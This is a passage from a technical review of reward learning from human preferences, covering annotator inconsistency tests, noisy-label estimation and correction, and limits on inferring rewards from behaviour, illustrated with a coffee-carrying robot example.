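| Misreads "helpful" in the same way every time | 86% | 86% | 86% |

Random clickers often answer a repeated item inconsistently, but so do careful readers who are indifferent between the options. A designer can separate the two groups by repeating pairs with a clear difference. In the coffee example, with β at 5, someone who wants the cup upright and chooses twice between a full cup and an empty one would give the same answer both times 99% of the time, compared with 50% for a random clicker.

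Repeating items is also a poor test if annotators remember their first answers. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 15 to 20 items per annotator, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and showing the repeat in a different session where possible. With 20 repeats, a rule that requires at least 14 matching answers would pass about 6% of annotators who click at random and fail 1.5% of those whose true rate of matching is 86%. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of a 10,000-label job adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

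Rewording the item catches preferences that depend on the wording. Annotators who click at random also fail this test, so a failure is informative only if the annotator answers consistently when the wording stays the same. The two versions must also mean the same thing. Different answers to "Is this response accurate?" and "Is this response accurate and complete?" wouldn't indicate a problem, because only the second question covers completeness.

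Swapping the order of the answers catches annotators who always click on the left, even though they get a perfect score on the other two tests. If every pair appears equally often in both orders, their votes split evenly between the two answers, which pulls the overall vote share toward 50%. Suppose one in five annotators always clicks left and the rest prefer the better answer 92% of the time. The better answer then gets 84% of the votes, and the Bradley-Terry model with β at 5 infers a reward gap of 0.33 when the true gap is 0.5.

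None of these tests detects the last annotator. "Helpful" could mean informative to one person and comforting to another, and each could apply their own meaning consistently. If half the annotators read it each way, an informative answer and a comforting one could split the votes evenly, and both would get the same learned reward.

Detecting this requires comparing groups. Differential item functioning analysis matches people from different groups who are similar on the quality being measured, then checks whether they respond differently to a particular item. It can show that the groups differ on the item but not why, and it misses a misreading that everyone shares, so Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest interviewing 10 to 20 annotators about how they interpret the criteria. Researchers can also ask separately how informative and how comforting each answer is. If the groups then agree, their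 dispute was about what the word meant. If they still disagree about which answer is better overall, they probably have different values, and a learner shouldn't treat the difference as noise.

### Inconsistency in PRISM and PluriHarms

Most preference data sets can't support these tests because annotators rarely see the same item twice. Ghafouri and colleagues used two data sets that partly support them. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot replies, and PluriHarms contains ratings from 100 people of how harmful various prompts are. They used a language model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

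These figures overstate how unreliable the annotators were. In 70 of the 136 PRISM pairs, the annotator had scored different replies to the same prompt, so a careful person could well have given different scores. In PluriHarms, four of the seven prompt pairs also differed in ways that should have affected the rating, according to the paper's own analysis.

Only 44 of the PRISM pairs had the same prompt, the same reply and the same model. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. So non-attitudes made up 57% of these inconsistencies, not 57% of all labels. The classification depended on whether the researchers thought anyone could have a stable preference about the content, so it's unsurprising that they classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like as non-attitudes.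 PRISM's scores also come from conversations, and the same reply may be more welcome in one conversation than another.

Three of the PluriHarms pairs contained the same request in different words. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

Individual swings like this are weak evidence that the wording was responsible. PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so we don't know how often people would have changed their rating by 30 points with the same wording. The averages are more informative:

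| Pair | Ratings more than 30 points apart | Average, first wording | Average, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degrees held by Goldman Sachs executives | 5.0% | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 22.2% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| Overriding reactor safety systems | 24.2% | 79.6 | 64.7 |

Large swings were about equally common for the app and the reactor. For the app, they nearly cancelled out, so a large group of annotators would give almost the same average with either wording. For the reactor, the wording moved the average by 15 points, and adding annotators wouldn't remove that difference. This is good evidence of a systematic effect if the two reactor requests are equally dangerous, which was one researcher's judgement.

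### Does filtering remove noise or opinions?

For their filtering analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure of inconsistency. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy and self-harm, then divided the variance of each annotator's ratings within a theme by the variance in random groups of the same annotator's ratings. A ratio near zero means the annotator rated everything in a theme alike, and a ratio of 1 means the theme made no difference.

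Annotators with a ratio below the median rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent annotators above it. The average for everyone lies about midway between the two halves, so removing the less consistent half would raise it by about 6.6 points. The paper's abstract mistakenly describes the 13.2-point gap as the shift caused by filtering.

The paper also reports that filtering flipped the majority harm classification for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and took a majority vote, counting ratings above 50 as harmful. In the appendix, the majority changed for 17 prompts when the panels came from the more consistent half of annotators, and for 11 when they came from the less consistent half. The paper doesn't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%, but they add up to 28, which would be 18.6% of about 150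 prompts. If that is how the figure was calculated, keeping only the more consistent annotators flipped about 11% of prompts. The paper also doesn't compare this with removing half the annotators at random, which would probably flip some close cases too.

More seriously, the ratio doesn't measure whether people change their minds. Suppose two annotators rate five prompts about weapons and five about privacy. Anna rates by topic, giving every weapons prompt 90 and every privacy prompt 30, so her ratio is zero. Ben gives 90 to prompts that ask for instructions and 10 to the rest. If two of the weapons prompts and three of the privacy prompts ask for instructions, his ratio is about 1.1. Even if Ben gave the same ratings every time, the filter would remove him and keep Anna.

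The filter would also tend to remove people who see less harm, since the ratio correlates at −0.65 with an annotator's average rating. Ghafouri and colleagues take this correlation as evidence that unstable judgements make the labels too permissive, but it could equally mean that permissive people judge case by case while strict people object to whole topics.

They reply in part that demographics, politics and psychological measures explained almost none of the inconsistency among 97 annotators. Filtering is therefore less likely to silence a particular demographic, but it could still silence people like Ben, whose views may be unusual within any group.

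Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that filtering can discard valid answers. They consider it most appropriate when the problems are confined to identifiable annotators or items, and they recommend reviewing flagged cases before excluding anyone. As a milder alternative, they suggest giving inconsistent annotators less weight. By that standard, PluriHarms is poorly suited to filtering, because its annotators varied continuously, with no separate cluster of bad ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce better reward models. A filter based on exact repeats of clear cases would be easier to defend, since it would keep Ben and remove people who answer at random.

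### When annotators share the same bad conditions

Repeat tests can also miss a condition that lasts throughout the job, because it affects both answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes a way to audit for such conditions in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on preference labels. The paper distinguishes an annotator's state, such as mood and attention, from lasting traits such as background. Annotators at the same company may face the same workload and see the same distressing material, so their judgements could shift in the same direction.

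Suppose that a fraction f of the labels come from people in an altered state, which raises the probability of choosing one answer by δ. If that probability was p₀ to begin with, the overall probability becomes

p = p₀ + f · δ.

In their example, 20% of the labels are affected and the shift is 15 percentage points. Multiplying 0.2 by 0.15 gives 0.03, so two answers that should tie at 0.50 end up at 0.53 and 0.47. A reward model that fits these labels exactly, with β at 1, gives the favoured answer an advantage of ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12.

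Training a language model on this reward can enlarge the effect. RLHF usually includes a penalty, with strength λ, for moving away from the original model. With ideal training, the advantage multiplies the odds of producing the favoured answer by exp(0.12/λ). The odds rise by 13% if λ is 1, but more than triple if λ is 0.1.

Collecting more labels under the same conditions doesn't reduce the 3-point shift, and it may not make the shift easy to detect, because annotators who work under the same conditions provide less independent evidence. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. They provide about as much information as 48 independent annotators. The standard error of a vote near 50% would rise from 1.6 points to 7.2, so a 3-point shift would be too small to distinguish from sampling error.

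These inputs are all illustrative. Nobody has measured f, δ or the correlation for people who label preferences, so the example shows only that a shared state could bias a reward model. There is evidence of psychological strain among content moderators and people who label harmful material, some of whom may also do preference work. But Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that direct evidence from preference ranking is limited.

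One of their predictions is that annotators will increasingly prefer replies that validate feelings unconditionally as they spend more time with distressing content. Testing this requires records that only the companies have. Their proposed pilot study would instead look for an emotional style in the replies of three versions of a public language model. The study could show whether the style is measurable, but not whether the annotators' state caused it.

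A more direct test would be to place repeated items at random points in each shift, or to assign rest breaks at random, and check whether answers move in a consistent direction. Checking a reward model against held-out labels from the same people would not reveal the bias, because those labels would share it.

### What an estimated noise rate counts

Some researchers try to estimate how many labels are wrong without asking annotators again. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran the open-source tool Cleanlab on five data sets. Cleanlab flags labels that conflict with a classifier's confident predictions.

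| Data set | Who labelled it | Labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

Pan and colleagues call these estimated noise ratios but say only that the flagged samples "potentially" contain noisy preferences. A label can be flagged because it is wrong, because the classifier is wrong, or because the annotator has a minority view. If 30% of people prefer comforting answers, a classifier that doesn't know who gave each label will predict the majority's choice, and the minority's labels will look like errors.

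A classifier can disagree with comparison labels even when every label is right. HH-RLHF and SHP record which of two responses people preferred, but Pan and colleagues' reward models score one response at a time. Whether a response won depends on the response it was compared with. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, pairs are random, and the better response always wins. A response of quality 0.6 then wins 60% of the time, so the best prediction is that it wins, and that prediction is wrong 40% of the time. Averaged over all levels of quality, a classifier given only a response's exact quality would disagree with 25% of the labels, even though all of them are correct. Cleanlab would flag fewer because it requires confident disagreement. This effect may explain some of the gap between the data sets, if the classifier was given the responses in HH-RLHF and SHP one at a time.

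A low rate of flagged labels doesn't prove that the labels are accurate either. If annotators all misread "helpful" in the same way, the classifier will learn the misreading and flag nothing. The 3.6% rate for HelpSteer therefore shows that its labels are predictable, but not that they reflect what people want. Pan and colleagues nevertheless cite the low rates as a reason to treat HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF as reliable ground truth in their experiments.

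### Remedies for different kinds of noise

The simplest remedy assumes that labels flip at random at a known rate. If the true share of votes for an answer is p and a fraction ρ of labels flip, the observed share is (1 − ρ)p + ρ(1 − p). A learner can fit this formula to the observed labels instead of fitting p to them directly. For example, if the true share is 92% and 20% of labels flip, the observed share is 75%. With β at 5, an uncorrected learner infers a reward gap of 0.22 instead of the true gap of 0.5, which a corrected learner recovers.

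Pan and colleagues tested a version of this correction by flipping 20% of the training labels and measuring each model's error on unaltered test labels. On HelpSteer, the correction reduced the mean squared error only slightly, from 0.083 to 0.080. The correction can also do harm when the noise isn't random. If a shared state has moved a tie from 50% to 53%, correcting for flips that never happened would push it further, to 55%.

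Pan and colleagues' own method, SelectiveRM, is for noise that depends on the item, such as when complicated answers are mislabeled more often. It tries to match each label with the model's prediction for a response of similar meaning. A match is worse the more the meanings differ and the further the label is from the prediction. SelectiveRM leaves out the labels with the worst matches, trains the model on the rest, and repeats the process as the predictions improve.

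SelectiveRM reduced the error on HelpSteer from 0.083 to 0.063, compared with 0.066 for the best competing methods. However, the paper describes the added noise only by how often labels of each class were flipped, so it isn't clear how much the noise depended on the item. The method also relies on the assumption that correct labels agree with those of similar responses, so it is likely to drop minority views and keep shared mistakes. Cleanlab's estimate determines how many labels are discarded, which would be 39% on HH-RLHF.

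A learner can assume a limit on the number of false labels and allow for the worst possible errors within it, instead of modelling the noise. Suppose 80 out of 100 people prefer answer A, and at most 10 labels are false. The true number is then between 70 and 90, so most people prefer A whatever caused the errors. With β at 5, the reward gap is between 0.17 and 0.44. If the vote were 55 to 45, the true number could be anywhere from 45 to 65, and the learner couldn't tell which answer most people prefer. Collecting more labels narrows the percentage range only if the limit on false labels grows more slowly than the total. If the limit is always 10% of the labels, the range stays at 10 percentage points either side. The limit has to come from something other than a count of flagged labels.

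A small trusted sample can correct a bias that the other remedies leave in place. Suppose ordinary annotators label 10,000 random pairs and prefer the more comforting answer 60% of the time. The annotators and a trusted panel, which has clear instructions and plenty of time, both label another 200 random pairs. Only the annotators choose the comforting answer in 22 of these pairs, and only the panel chooses it in four. The annotators therefore favour comforting answers more than the panel does by 18/200, or 9 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 51%.

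The corrected estimate has a standard error of about 2.5 points, compared with 3.5 for the panel's 200 labels alone. The cheap labels help here because the two groups disagreed on only 13% of pairs. If they had disagreed on 25%, with the same 9-point bias, the corrected estimate would be no more precise than the panel's alone. Measuring a small bias also takes many trusted labels. With disagreement on 13% of pairs, measuring a 3-point shift with a standard error of 1.5 points would take about 570.

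The panel must also be free of the bias it is meant to correct. Well-rested experts could reveal the effect of exhaustion, but if the experts misread "helpful" in the same way as the annotators, the measured bias from that misreading would be zero.

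## Why behaviour alone does not fix the reward

Like the correction from a trusted panel, the other methods so far rely on outside knowledge of a person's options, errors or attention. More data on behaviour can't replace that knowledge, because even a complete record of what someone would do in every situation doesn't settle what they want.

### The scale of the reward

In the Boltzmann model, β and the reward appear only as a product, so doubling every reward and halving β leaves every choice probability the same. Adding a constant to every reward also leaves the probabilities unchanged.

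For a single person this is often harmless, because the learner still gets the order of the options and the relative sizes of the gaps right. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a learner with the wrong β still ranks every policy correctly if it has unlimited data. (With only a few labels, too high a β can still mislead it.)

The scale matters when a robot has to weigh one person's reward against another's. Suppose two flatmates share the coffee robot. One prefers the recording with a 25% spill 92% of the time, and the other prefers the one with a 75% spill 92% of the time. If β is 5 for both, each has a reward gap of 0.5 and the two gaps cancel out. If the second flatmate is more careless, with a β of 2.5, the same labels imply a gap of 1 for that flatmate, and the robot should spill the coffee to maximize the total. A designer could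 rescale both rewards to run from 0 to 1, but that would only assume that the flatmates care equally.

### Any behaviour fits any reward

The product of β and the reward also stays the same if both change sign. Someone with a negative β tends to pick the option they value less, so a person with a β of −5 who wants a spill acts exactly like a person with a β of 5 who wants the cup upright. Learners avoid this problem by assuming that β is positive, which the data can't confirm.

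Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the problem is much more general. They model a person as a planner combined with a reward, and assume that the learner knows the person's behaviour perfectly. The learner then has to work out which planner and reward produced that behaviour.

Take a person who can either keep the cup level or tip it out, and who wants either "upright" or "spill". There are only four possible planners:

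| Planner | Action under "upright" | Action under "spill" |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Keep level | Tip out |
| Anti-rational | Tip out | Keep level |
| Always level | Keep level | Keep level |
| Always tip | Tip out | Tip out |

Suppose the person keeps the cup level. Four of the eight combinations of planner and reward fit this behaviour: a rational person who wants the cup upright, an anti-rational person who wants a spill, a person who always keeps it level and wants it upright, and a person who always keeps it level and wants a spill. Each reward appears in two of the four, so if all eight combinations were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the person wants the cup upright stays at 50%.

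Any observed behaviour is compatible with any reward, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour.

Watching the person in more situations doesn't fix the reward either. If people are perfectly rational, a learner can remove much of the ambiguity by observing them in many different environments. But an anti-rational person with the opposite reward acts like the rational person in every environment.

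A robot that doesn't know the person's reward can do badly. If the right action is worth one unit more than the wrong one, a robot that keeps the cup level with probability q loses 1 − q on average when the person wants it upright, and q when they want a spill. Its worst-case loss is smallest when it tosses a fair coin, and even then is half a unit. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a more general result by Everitt and colleagues, that whatever policy the robot follows, some reward makes its loss at least half of the largest loss possible.

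### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Anti-rationality sounds contrived, so we might expect a preference for simplicity to rule it out.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. They consider three absurd explanations of a person's behaviour:

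- The person wants nothing, and their planner produces the behaviour regardless.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they in fact do, and greedily takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets a reward of −1 for doing whatever they in fact do, and greedily takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

All three absurd explanations are among the simplest available. A short program can reproduce the behaviour from any explanation that fits by applying its planner to its reward, so no such explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Each absurd explanation takes only a few extra lines of code to build from the behaviour, so it is almost as simple as any explanation that fits can be.

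Another explanation of the same behaviour is about as short as the true one. It puts a minus sign in front of the reward and another in the planner to cancel it, which gives the opposite reward without changing the behaviour.

These proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language, in which the operations they use are short. Someone could design a language that encodes the true explanation as a single character, but they would have to know that explanation first. Explanations of "about the same length" can also still differ by some bits. A simplicity prior usually halves the probability for each extra bit, so a ten-bit difference would favour the shorter explanation by a factor of about a thousand. But which explanation is shorter would depend on the language, so the difference would not be evidence about the person.

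Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is far more complex than the absurd ones, in which case a preference for simplicity would mislead the learner. They argue that the true planner has to specify the exact size of every bias. It would have to explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. They also point out that people disagree about what counts as rational, even with their own earlier judgements. The conjecture is plausible but unproven. Their proven result is weaker, but it still means the learner can't rely on simplicity to pick out the true reward.

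### Assumptions that break the tie

People constantly infer each other's preferences, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation. They call these "normative assumptions" because the assumptions concern what people are likely to want and what counts as acting sensibly.

Weak assumptions about how people choose can make the reward much easier to identify. In the example with two actions, ruling out the anti-rational planner raises the probability of "upright" from 50% to 67%. Also ruling out the planners that ignore the reward raises it to 100%. It's harder to rule out the possibility that a person is rational in almost every task but makes a consistent mistake in one, like the user with the tilted camera. The learner can assume that people generally get what they want and still not know which tasks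 are the exceptions.

Psychology could supply the planner instead, since researchers have measured many biases in experiments. But experimenters can call an answer a mistake only if they assume something about what the participants wanted, such as more money rather than less. Few people would dispute that assumption, so the experiments are a good reply to the claim that we can know nothing about human planners. They help less with a particular person, because the learner needs to know how strong each of that person's biases is in the specific task.

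The person could also say that they want the cup level, but in Armstrong and Mindermann's framework speech is another action, and an anti-rational person who wanted a spill would say the same thing. A statement is still useful if we have more reason to trust what people say they want than how well they steer a joystick. Different kinds of feedback therefore help when we can defend different assumptions about them.

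Another option is to look at how the person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Her cards are almost certain to win, but Bob is betting as if he holds the one hand that beats hers. Alice calls, which could mean that she wants money and trusts the odds, or that she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him and believes he has that hand. If we could read her algorithm, we would see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. We would still have to know which parts of the algorithm represent the cards and which represent Bob, which is hard when the algorithm is in a human brain.

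### How wrong the model can be

No model of a person is exactly right, so it matters which mistakes a learner can survive. Skalse and Abate study a learner that has unlimited data and finds a reward under which its assumed model, f, reproduces the person's behaviour. The person in fact follows a different model, g. They call f robust to this mistake if three conditions hold:

- If the person did follow f, the learner would find a reward equivalent to the true one.
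- f can reproduce any behaviour that g can produce.
- Whenever f with one reward gives the same behaviour as g with another, the two rewards are equivalent.

"Equivalent" can mean that two rewards rank all policies in the same order, or only that they agree on which policies are best. Skalse and Abate apply both standards to the three most common models of human choice: perfect choice, the Boltzmann model, and maximum causal entropy. In maximum causal entropy, the person maximizes their reward plus a bonus for keeping their actions unpredictable. This matches the Boltzmann model for a single choice, but in a sequence of choices the person also accounts for their own future randomness.

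| Model the learner assumes | When it finds the best policies | When it ranks all policies correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | The person sometimes takes every action, and takes the best ones most often | The person follows the Boltzmann model with any β |
| Perfect choices | The person takes every optimal action and no others | Never |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | The person follows the same model with any weight on the bonus |

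The difference between the two standards matters if someone keeps the cup level 60% of the time and otherwise slips at random, with a 10% chance of each of the four spills. A Boltzmann learner correctly infers that a level cup is best, but it also infers that emptying the cup is no worse than spilling a quarter of it, which is false if the person wants the cup upright. A learner that assumes perfect choices does worse. It treats every action the person takes as optimal, so it concludes that all five outcomes are equally good.

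This favours the Boltzmann model when errors are random, but constraints and systematic errors break the condition on the best action. The person with the awkward joystick spills 75% more often than anything else, so the learner won't discover, even from unlimited data, that the person wants the cup level.

Skalse and Abate also show that nearly any model can lead to the wrong optimal policies if the learner is wrong about how the environment responds to actions or how the person discounts the future. For example, suppose someone can have tea now, which they value at 1, or coffee tomorrow, which they will value at 1.2 when it arrives. They multiply tomorrow's rewards by a discount factor of 0.9, so the coffee is worth 1.08 to them today and they slightly prefer it. A learner that knows the value of the tea but assumes no discounting infers that the coffee will be worth 1.08 when it arrives.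 A robot that plans with this inferred reward and the correct discount factor then calculates that the coffee is worth 0.97 today, so it brings tea.

The loss here is small because the two options were nearly tied. Skalse and Abate presume that a nearly correct discount factor leads to nearly correct policies, though their analysis doesn't cover this. That seems reasonable over a few steps but not over many. If a person's discount factor is 0.99 and the learner assumes 0.97, it will overestimate a reward 100 steps away by a factor of 7.7. A robot that could collect that reward immediately would then give up far too much to get it.

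### Goals and beliefs

Economists who study dynamic discrete choice, where each choice affects later ones, compare the number of unknown rewards with the number of independent probabilities that behaviour provides. With 10 situations and 5 actions in each, there are 50 unknown rewards but only 40 independent probabilities, four per situation. The learner is therefore 10 numbers short even if it already knows the person's discount factor and beliefs about the effects of their actions.

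A common remedy is to set the reward of one action in every situation, for example by assuming that doing nothing is worth zero. Rawat and Rust warn that this assumption is far from harmless. If it is wrong, the model will still fit the observed behaviour perfectly but may make false predictions about new situations.

A person takes a tray from a counter and then carries it to a desk, which is the only thing they can do once they have it. One candidate reward gives 1 for taking the tray and 0 for carrying it. Another gives −2 for taking it and 3 for carrying it. Both total 1, so they predict the same behaviour. But if someone locks the door between the counter and the desk, a robot with the first reward still takes the tray, while a robot with the second leaves it because taking it would now earn only −2.

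This is an instance of potential-based reward shaping. For a discount factor γ and any function h that assigns a number to each state, the reward

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[h(s′)] − h(s)

leads to the same behaviour as r, where s′ is the state that follows action a in state s. In the example, γ is 1 and h is −3 while the person holds the tray and 0 otherwise. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that a learner can recover the reward up to a constant by observing the person in two environments that respond to actions in sufficiently different ways. Here that would mean watching the person with the door unlocked and with it locked.

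That proof applies when the learner knows what the person believes. Otherwise, the learner can mistake a difference in beliefs for a difference in goals. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a person who wants a robot to reach some treasure quickly, with a reward of −1 for each step. The person compares two short clips. In clip A the robot takes one step to the left, and in clip B it takes two steps towards the treasure. People with this same goal can give opposite labels, depending on what they believe about the grid. Someone who thinks the left side is a dead end prefers B, while someone who thinks the grid wraps around, so that leaving on the left brings the robot out on the right, prefers A.

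What a learner infers from these labels depends on how it scores a clip:

- **Partial return** adds up the rewards within the clip. It predicts that everyone with this goal prefers A, which costs less, so a preference for B looks like a taste for the steps themselves.
- **Cumulative advantage** measures how good each action was compared with the best one available, assuming that the person understands the environment. If the person wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, the learner infers a large reward on the left.
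- **Bootstrapped return** adds up the rewards within the clip and then adds the person's own estimate of what will follow. That estimate can be wrong without distorting the reward.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that the third score can separate goals from beliefs. They assume that the person judges each clip by how they imagine it will continue, and that some reward describes what the person wants. Under these assumptions, if a reward and an estimate together explain all the person's comparisons, that reward ranks complete futures correctly.

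"All their comparisons" is a strong requirement because it includes comparisons between clips that start in different places. If both clips in every pair start in the same place, the learner can move value between the reward and the estimate of the future without changing any answer, much as it could move value between taking the tray and carrying it. The theorem also assumes that the person chooses sensibly given their beliefs, so it shows what is possible with a normative assumption and doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann.

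Researchers can also use a known reward to infer unknown beliefs from behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe a study in which Anderson and colleagues (2025) inferred what professional tennis players believe about their serves by assuming that the players want to win the game and restricting the form of their beliefs.

Even knowing the reward isn't always enough to predict what a system will choose. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers an AI system that chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how each one works in its current patients. An observer who can see the outcomes wants to predict which treatment the system would favour for patients whose blood pressure is controlled by another drug. The system's behaviour so far narrows its preference for the second treatment to between −0.4 and 0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1, so the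 observer can't tell which treatment it would choose.

### Error or missing information

Sometimes the person knows something that the learner doesn't. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who choose between two treatments. Treatment A is best for the 25% of patients with low blood pressure, and treatment B is best for everyone else. The doctors always choose correctly, but the data set doesn't include blood pressure.

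In a standard learner's data, the patients look identical and 75% of them get B. The learner infers that B is better and that the doctors make the wrong decision a quarter of the time. With β at 5, it infers a reward gap of ln(3)/5, or about 0.22. A system that acted on this reward would give B to everybody and mistreat every patient with low blood pressure. More records would only make the 75% estimate more precise.

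The data fit both explanations equally well. Benac and colleagues say the choice between them depends on whether we trust the data collection or the doctors. They choose to trust the doctors and ask how much information must be missing for the doctors' decisions to look nearly optimal.

The method first fits an ordinary reward to the recorded data. It then keeps that reward fixed and gives each patient's record its own adjustments, which raise or lower the reward for particular actions in particular regions of the data. The learner looks for small adjustments that explain the decisions the fixed reward doesn't explain. The total size of a record's adjustments, averaged over all records, is the measure of missing information.

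In a simplified version of the treatment example, we can require the adjusted reward to give every actual decision a probability of 95%. The adjustment needed is 0.37 for patients who got B and 0.81 for patients who got A, for an average of 0.48. If only 5% of patients had low blood pressure, the average would be 0.06, because the shared reward would already explain nearly all the decisions.

Benac and colleagues tested the method on simulated navigation, a cancer treatment simulator, and records of how clinicians treated low blood pressure in intensive care. They hid different amounts of information from the learner each time.

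| Test | Information available to the learner | Accuracy without adjustments | Accuracy with adjustments | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | One hidden fact, one decision | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation | One hidden fact, two decisions | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation | Two hidden facts, two decisions | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Cancer | All but one weak predictor | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
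| Cancer | Time and two tissue measurements | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Cancer | Time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | Everything recorded | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

(The navigation accuracies cover only the places where the hidden facts affect the decision.)

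As expected, the sizes grow when the learner loses useful information and barely change when it loses weak predictors. In the navigation tasks, they depend on the number of hidden facts, not the number of decisions.

The improvement in accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the method fits each record's adjustments to the same decisions it then predicts. In the intensive care test, the method had 120 adjustable numbers for each patient's stay.

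The measure also can't show that anything is missing. If the doctors had ignored blood pressure and given A to a random quarter of their patients, the records would look the same and the average adjustment would still be 0.48. The 5.63 for intensive care could therefore reflect what clinicians saw at the bedside, or mistakes, or disagreements about treatment. It is best read as how much must be missing if the clinicians were right. A large value is a good reason to collect more data before deciding that experts made mistakes.

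### A set of rewards instead of one

A learner that can't identify the reward can still report the feasible reward set, which is every reward that fits the observed behaviour. As originally defined, this set contains all the rewards under which the demonstrated behaviour is optimal, so it requires a perfect demonstrator.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the requirement that demonstrators behave optimally. Each demonstrator has a declared bound on how far their behaviour's reward can fall below the best possible. The learner keeps the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within their bound.

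In the following coffee example, no demonstrator keeps the cup level. One always spills 25% of the coffee and has a bound of 0.25, while another always spills 50% and has a bound of 0.5. The candidate rewards include "quarter" and "half", which work like "three-quarters" but with smaller targets.

| Candidate reward | Loss from a 25% spill | Loss from a 50% spill | Within both bounds? |
|---|---|---|---|
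| "Upright" | 0.25 | 0.5 | Yes |
| "Quarter" | 0 | 0.25 | Yes |
| "Half" | 0.25 | 0 | Yes |
| "Three-quarters" | 0.5 | 0.25 | No |
| "Spill" | 0.75 | 0.5 | No |
| All outcomes equal | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The bounds rule out "spill" and "three-quarters", but four candidates remain, including one under which no outcome is better than any other. Kim and colleagues suggest adding information about how much better one demonstrator is than another. If we know that the first demonstrator does better by at least 0.25, only "upright" and "quarter" remain.

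The scale problem also arises here. Dividing every reward by ten would divide the losses by ten, so "spill" would fall within both bounds. Kim and colleagues prevent this by requiring rewards to be non-negative and to add up to one.

They prove that adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the set, and they give two guarantees about the rewards that remain in it. The first applies when some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to optimal behaviour. The second doesn't require anyone to be close to optimal, but the demonstrators must between them expose every seriously wrong reward, with bounds tight enough to exclude it. In the coffee example, the first demonstrator excludes "spill" only because their bound is 0.25, and a bound of 0.75 would not have excluded it.

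A bound that is too tight is worse, since a bound of 0.2 for the same demonstrator would exclude "upright" even if it were true. The method avoids assuming a probability for each choice, but choosing the bounds still requires a normative assumption. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be unknown in practice and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance.

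The method was tested in a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts, where each simulated demonstrator knew about only one shortcut. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the loss of the truly optimal policy under the inferred reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum-entropy learner, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that learner kept fitting the detours that most demonstrators took.

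In a second test, a small language model learned from up to five demonstrators to judge sequences of arithmetic tool calls. Each demonstrator could use only one tool correctly. The model scored the correct sequence higher than a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The maximum-entropy learner averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing. Both tests used artificial demonstrators with simple gaps in their knowledge, so the results support the theory but don't show that anyone could set suitable bounds for real people.

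Both tests also had to pick a single reward from the set, by looking for one that scored the demonstrators well above a much worse baseline policy. A robot doesn't always need to pick one. Rawat and Rust cite results showing that some predictions about new situations are the same for every reward that fits. In the coffee example, "upright" and "quarter" differ on whether the robot should spill anything at all, but if it can only choose between spilling 50% and 75%, 50% scores higher under both.

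## Inferring which process produced the choices

Even a set of feasible rewards depends on an assumption about how the person chose. When someone spills 75% of the coffee, which rewards are feasible depends on whether they chose freely, had nothing better available or weren't trying. A learner can infer the process behind the choices together with the reward instead of assuming it in advance. In the simplest version, β is the only unknown part of that process.

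### Situational confidence

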